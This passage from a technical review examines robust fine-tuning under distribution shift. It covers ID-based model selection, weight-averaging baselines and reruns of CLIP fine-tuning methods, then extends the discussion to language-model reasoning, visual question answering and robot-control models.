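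A separate OOD validation set, such as the one in WILDS, avoids reusing the test images but still provides extra information. Scores obtained with it are therefore comparable only with those of other methods that used it. AutoFT, for example, should not be ranked against methods tuned only on ID data.

Even with strict ID selection, some information about the test sets gets into a method's design. Researchers have used the same five ImageNet variants for years, and they keep ideas that raise scores on them. The default mixing coefficient for weight averaging is a mild example, because Wortsman and colleagues chose it partly based on results from these test sets.

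### When ID accuracy is a poor guide

Selecting models on in-distribution (ID) data works well if models with higher ID accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, as Miller and colleagues found on several datasets. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where the relationship reverses.

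Their main example is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten more seeds, for one to ten epochs. Within almost every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which gave a wider range of accuracies and made the trade-off obvious. Inverse patterns also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

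Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends between ID and OOD accuracy because of the models they sampled. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy.

They attribute this to reliance on spurious features. They prove that, in a linear model, using one more spurious feature lowers the ID loss, and raises the OOD loss if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also make the correlation negative.

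ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well across models of very different quality, but it may be useless or misleading among versions of one strong model with nearly equal ID accuracy. This is often a problem when fine-tuning CLIP, because a higher learning rate can raise ImageNet accuracy while lowering accuracy under shift.

ID selection is therefore fair but can make useful methods look ineffective. If a method improves robustness by giving up some ID accuracy, tuning its strength on ID data tends to turn the method off, as it probably would have for DRM on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. Comparing methods at equal ID accuracy avoids this problem.

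### Giving the baseline the same help

Weight averaging takes almost no extra compute, so researchers should compare a new method with an averaged baseline as well as a plain one. The table shows Goyal and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16 as mean OOD accuracy on the five ImageNet variants. They chose each mixing coefficient using ID validation data.

| Method | Without averaging | Lead over standard fine-tuning | With averaging | Lead over averaged standard fine-tuning |
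|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 54.8 | – | 61.3 | – |
| L2-SP | 57.9 | +3.1 | 58.9 | −2.4 |
| LP-FT | 60.5 | +5.7 | 61.8 | +0.5 |
| FLYP | 60.2 | +5.4 | 63.2 | +1.9 |

Averaging nearly eliminates LP-FT's lead and reverses L2-SP's. LP-FT's remaining half-point lead also comes with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy (82.1% against 82.5%). These methods and averaging apparently recover much of the same lost accuracy, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains. Averaging also shrinks DRM's lead over FLYP on these test sets.

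The pattern differs on iWildCam, where averaging raised FLYP's lead over standard fine-tuning from 0.6 to 2.1 points. But the baseline's scores did not change, which suggests that ID selection gave a coefficient of 1, meaning no averaging. With a larger CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 OOD points on this dataset by averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$. FLYP's larger lead may therefore partly reflect an unlucky choice of coefficient for the baseline.

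Differences in the pre-trained model can matter even more. Goyal and colleagues report that FLYP beat the top entry on the iWildCam leaderboard, a model soup, by 2.7 OOD points (46.0 to 43.3). But FLYP used ViT-L/14@336, which takes higher-resolution images than the soup's ViT-L. In *Dual Risk Minimization*, switching from ViT-L/14 to ViT-L/14@336 raised the OOD score of FLYP with averaging by 5.0 points. So the leaderboard result cannot show that FLYP is the better method, although Goyal and colleagues also found gains from FLYP when all methods used the same model.

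Prompts affect the comparison too. On ImageNet, using one template instead of 80 weakened the zero-shot model and so slightly lowered accuracy after averaging.

### Reruns under one protocol

Yuan and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied penalties and averaging in isolation. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the main penalties, averaging methods and DRM together on both ImageNet and WILDS with equal tuning for each method, though a few narrower comparisons exist.

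Singh and colleagues counted a method as an improvement only if it raised both OOD accuracy and effective robustness. In their tests of CLIP ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, only weight averaging with the original model significantly improved robustness with both full and limited training data. The other methods they tested included LP-FT and model soups.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reran several methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 with the same prompts, preprocessing and training schedule. Average OOD accuracy was 56.6% for standard fine-tuning, 55.3% for FLYP, 57.6% for TPGM and 58.1% for weight averaging. This average includes transfer to other tasks as well as shifted versions of ImageNet, so it cannot be compared directly with the usual five-set mean.

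Using the same schedule for every method can also leave some better tuned than others. FLYP scored 2.7 points below standard fine-tuning on ImageNet itself, whereas Goyal and colleagues found it 1.2 points ahead with ViT-B/16. The shared schedule may not have suited FLYP's contrastive loss. All the methods may also have been undertrained, since standard fine-tuning reached only 74.9% on ImageNet, while the best single ViT-B/32 in *Model soups* reached 80.4%.

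The broadest rerun, by Teterwak and colleagues, covers DomainBed. They started every method from the same CLIP-style ViT-B/16 and used the settings each method's developers recommended. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five datasets, split by how well each image matched the text for its correct class before fine-tuning.

| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
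| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| MPA (averages weights during training) | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO (keeps features close to the original) | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood (averages weights and uses text similarities) | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domains too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the newer method, only tied with a combination of two older ones on poorly matched images. The ERM baseline may be weak, because it scored below the zero-shot model on both groups of images. A lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap between ERM and the other methods.

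### What relative gains can still show

One could reply that the concern about familiar test data applies equally to every method. Two methods that start from the same CLIP model build on pre-training with the same sketches, so the difference between their scores must come from fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning methods that stay closer to CLIP benefit more when its pre-training data included images similar to the test images. On a style absent from that data, the original model would be less accurate, and staying close to it would probably help less.

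The DomainBed results suggest that much of the benefit nevertheless remains. CLIPood's lead over ERM was 13.6 points on well-matched images and 10.1 on poorly matched ones. An image may match poorly because it was unfamiliar, or because the object is small or shares the scene with other things. In either case, the pre-trained model was weak on these images, and preserving its features helped there too.

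The overlap also matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who wants to label cartoons and product photographs benefits from a model that retains what it learned about them in pre-training, whether or not that counts as generalisation. The scores are less reassuring for images that CLIP handles poorly. On the poorly matched images from TerraIncognita, a camera-trap dataset, the best method reached 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for a model whose training data included those camera locations.

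## Do the findings hold for models other than CLIP?

The findings hold only partly for other models. Robot-control models lose accuracy under shift much as CLIP does, and keeping them close to a pre-trained model helps. In one large comparison on visual question answering, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on every shifted dataset, and averaging with the original weights undid much of that gain. For language models, whether accuracy outside the training task rises or falls depends largely on the training data. No one appears to have tested DRM on any of these models, which lack the fixed list of classes it requires.

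### Language models: averaging two checkpoints

A language model usually samples its reasoning at random, so its answers to the same problem can vary. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is right, and Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. If a problem's Pass@1 is $\rho$, its Pass@K is $1-(1-\rho)^K$.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@K at larger K peaked early and then fell, because the models came to repeat nearly the same reasoning on every attempt. Taking an equal average of the final weights and those saved after the first epoch recovered almost all of the lost Pass@K and improved Pass@1 too. When a procedure picked one answer from many attempts at each MATH500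 mathematics problem, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final one.

Suppose two models both have an average Pass@1 of 50%. One has a 50% chance on every problem, and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With four attempts, the first solves 94% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper limit on average Pass@K:

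$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Pass@K}] \le 1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{K/2}$$

Fine-tuning lowered the average error but made success more uneven across problems. Sampling more randomly reduced that unevenness but raised the average error. Weight averaging was the only method that reduced both.

Most of these results come from test problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they are not evidence about distribution shift. The reference model is also an early fine-tuned one, whereas WiSE-FT uses the pre-trained model. In the one out-of-distribution test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general mathematics, science and coding questions and tested it on AIME24, a mathematics competition. Averaging again improved both measures, but the training data already included mathematics, so the shift was modest.

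### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared two ways of training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has it produce its own answers and rewards the good ones.

In their card game, the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, but in the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model trains with compass directions and must then use "left" and "right". The prompt includes the new rule each time. The table gives OOD success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, in percent.

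| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept answering in compass directions, not that it lost the ability to navigate. RL also did better than SFT when only the images changed, for example from black card suits to red ones. But it needed some SFT first to stabilize the model's output format.

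Later work shows that SFT does not always narrow a model this way. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B had improved little on some of these subjects and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, its performance on several OOD tests dipped and then rose above the starting level. The table gives final scores in percent.

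| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long, verified solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the thinking steps | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

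Training on an arithmetic game raised the science score by 9 points, so the model must have learned something more general than mathematical content. Ren and colleagues point to habits such as checking a result and backtracking. Unlike CLIP, which loses an existing ability in fine-tuning, this model acquires a new one that helps on other tasks. Weaker models improved less and tended to copy only the length of the solutions.

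Ren and colleagues did not run RL on the same problems, so their results show that SFT can generalise but not that it matches RL. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT on suitable data can equal or beat RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, and filters the SFT data to narrow the gap. Both papers try to improve SFT by choosing training examples rather than by choosing which pre-trained features to keep.

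RL may also keep a model closer to its starting point without any explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task predicted how much the model forgot, under both SFT and RL. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), however, the correlation between this divergence and losses on other tasks was only 0.52. Both studies concern old skills rather than robustness on the new task.

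### Questions about images: FRAMES-VQA

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested methods from the CLIP literature on a model that generates its answers. They used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma-3B, a Google model for images and text, on about 444,000 questions from the VQAv2 dataset. They used the original weights as the reference.

The OOD tests used nine other datasets. Six are "near" shifts: two have objects edited out of the images, and the other four have, respectively, rephrased questions, different answer frequencies, examples where shortcuts combining image and question give the wrong answer, and questions that people wrote to fool a model. Of the three "far" shifts, one requires reading text in images, one uses poor-quality photographs, and one requires outside knowledge. The table gives accuracies in percent.

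| Method | VQAv2 (ID) | Near OOD | Far OOD | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 | 55.0 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.5 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 | 63.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the OOD average by 25 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did less harm here because it used the same loss as pre-training, as FLYP does. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. LLaVA-7B, a chat model, scored only 3.3% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning, which probably understates how many of the questions it could answer.

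Weight averaging failed because equal mixing gave too much influence to the original model, which was much weaker than the fine-tuned one. Under shift, the averaged model still scored higher than the mean of the two models' accuracies (53.5% against 49.9%). Choosing α by ID accuracy would have avoided the drop on VQAv2, since the options include α = 1, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Equal mixing can still help when the original model is weak, as it did for CLIP on iWildCam.

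The two best methods limit how far each layer can move. FTP, the projection method described earlier, gained 4 points on the far sets but lost 4.5 points on VQAv2. SPD (selective projection decay) pulls a layer further towards its original weights only when the next gradient step would already move it that way. SPD gained about one point on both ID and OOD data, so its gain is not specific to distribution shift. It selects layers by the direction of their updates, without regard to what their features represent.

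The average over the near shifts is a lenient test. On the set with different answer frequencies, every method scored within half a point of its VQAv2 score, so this set hardly tested robustness to shift. One of the edited-image sets was easier than VQAv2, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.4% on it. Changes to the questions seem to matter more than changes to the images. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between how unusual a question was and how unusual the model's combined representation was from 0.34 to 0.48, while the correlation for images fell slightly.

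### Robot control

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model pre-trained on images and text, then fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations. For these models, OOD means new objects, backgrounds, camera angles or layouts, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a green mug. When they told it to pick up a pink one, it took the green mug in 90% of trials. They conclude that fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge of colour. The model may instead have learned to ignore the colour word, since it never had to choose a different mug in training. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) found that colour was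 the one kind of knowledge that survived robot training in OpenVLA, a widely used model. With traffic signs, which robot data rarely contain, OpenVLA succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 48% for the model it came from.

Four methods keep the robot model close to some reference:

- Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, average the weights of a general robot policy before and after fine-tuning, as in WiSE-FT.
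- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, extend SPD with a limit that is strictest in the first vision layers and falls steadily to zero in the last language layers.
- Kachaev and colleagues pull the model's middle layers towards the features of a separate, frozen vision model.
- Dalal and colleagues penalise changes in the features of every layer, relative to a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. This is close to LDIFS.

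| Study | OOD test | Without protection, % | With protection, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Two real tasks in new scenes | 30–50 | Over 60 and nearly 80 |
| Huang and colleagues | Four real tasks with new objects or arrangements | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| Kachaev and colleagues | Simulation, new objects and instructions | 53 | 61 |
| Dalal and colleagues | Simulation, changed wording, objects and positions | 61.0 | 71.9 |

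These gains are large, but not all of them are gains in robustness. In the real-robot test of *MAPS*, success rose by 32.5 points on the training tasks, slightly more than the 30 points gained on the new ones. Each task had only ten trials. Yadav and colleagues chose α on one OOD scene before testing on two others, so they used information that a user might not have. Their result is still notable because averaging with the original policy helped in simulation, even though that policy could hardly do the new tasks. The benefit also grew with the amount of robot data in pre-training.

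The studies disagree about which part of the model to protect. In one simulation, *MAPS* reports an out-of-distribution success rate of 8.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 13.6% with an equal limit on all parts. Freezing one of the two vision encoders gave 33.6%, and the full method gave 35.8%. Kachaev and colleagues also froze the vision encoder, and success fell to between 1% and 5%. Yadav and colleagues found that averaging only the language part worked as well as averaging the whole model.

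The starting models may explain this. *MAPS* began with a model that had never controlled a robot, so its language layers had to change a great deal. The other two studies began with models already trained on robot data. So a rule about which modules to protect may not work for a different starting model.

RL helps here too. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) trained OpenVLA on up to 64,000 demonstrations and found that SFT stopped improving at about 16,000. RL matched the SFT model in the training setting and did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables. Because the two models were about equal in the training setting, this difference is better evidence of robustness than most of the gains above.

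None of the four protection methods separates the features that define a task from those that only accompany it. Dalal and colleagues come closest, by adding a second loss that trains the model to name the direction of each movement with one of six words, such as "left" or "up". The feature penalty alone raised success from 61.0% to 68.1%, and adding the direction words raised it to 71.9%. Shuffling the words, so that "forward" might mean "right", lowered success to 61.4% even with the feature penalty still in place, so the meaning of the text clearly mattered. DRM still lacks a similar control.

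### Why DRM does not transfer directly

DRM's descriptions, scores and soft labels all depend on a fixed list of classes, and open-ended answers have no comparable list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Many of them mean the same thing, and almost none occur in the training data.

A deeper obstacle is that the core features change with the request. The badge and body shape are core features for the question "What make is this car?", but colour is the core feature for "What colour is this car?" A description would therefore have to fit the question as well as the answer. For a robot, the colour of a mug matters only when the instruction or the scene makes it relevant. The robot's output is also a series of continuous movements, with no classes.

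The model being trained does not have to be CLIP, since DRM also improved a ResNet-50 with no text encoder. But DRM still needs a fixed set of labels to predict, which in that case were species. Multiple-choice answers would meet this requirement, as would a small set of intermediate labels such as the six direction words. One could describe what should determine each direction, for example that the target lies to the left of the gripper, and derive soft labels from how clearly the image fits each description.
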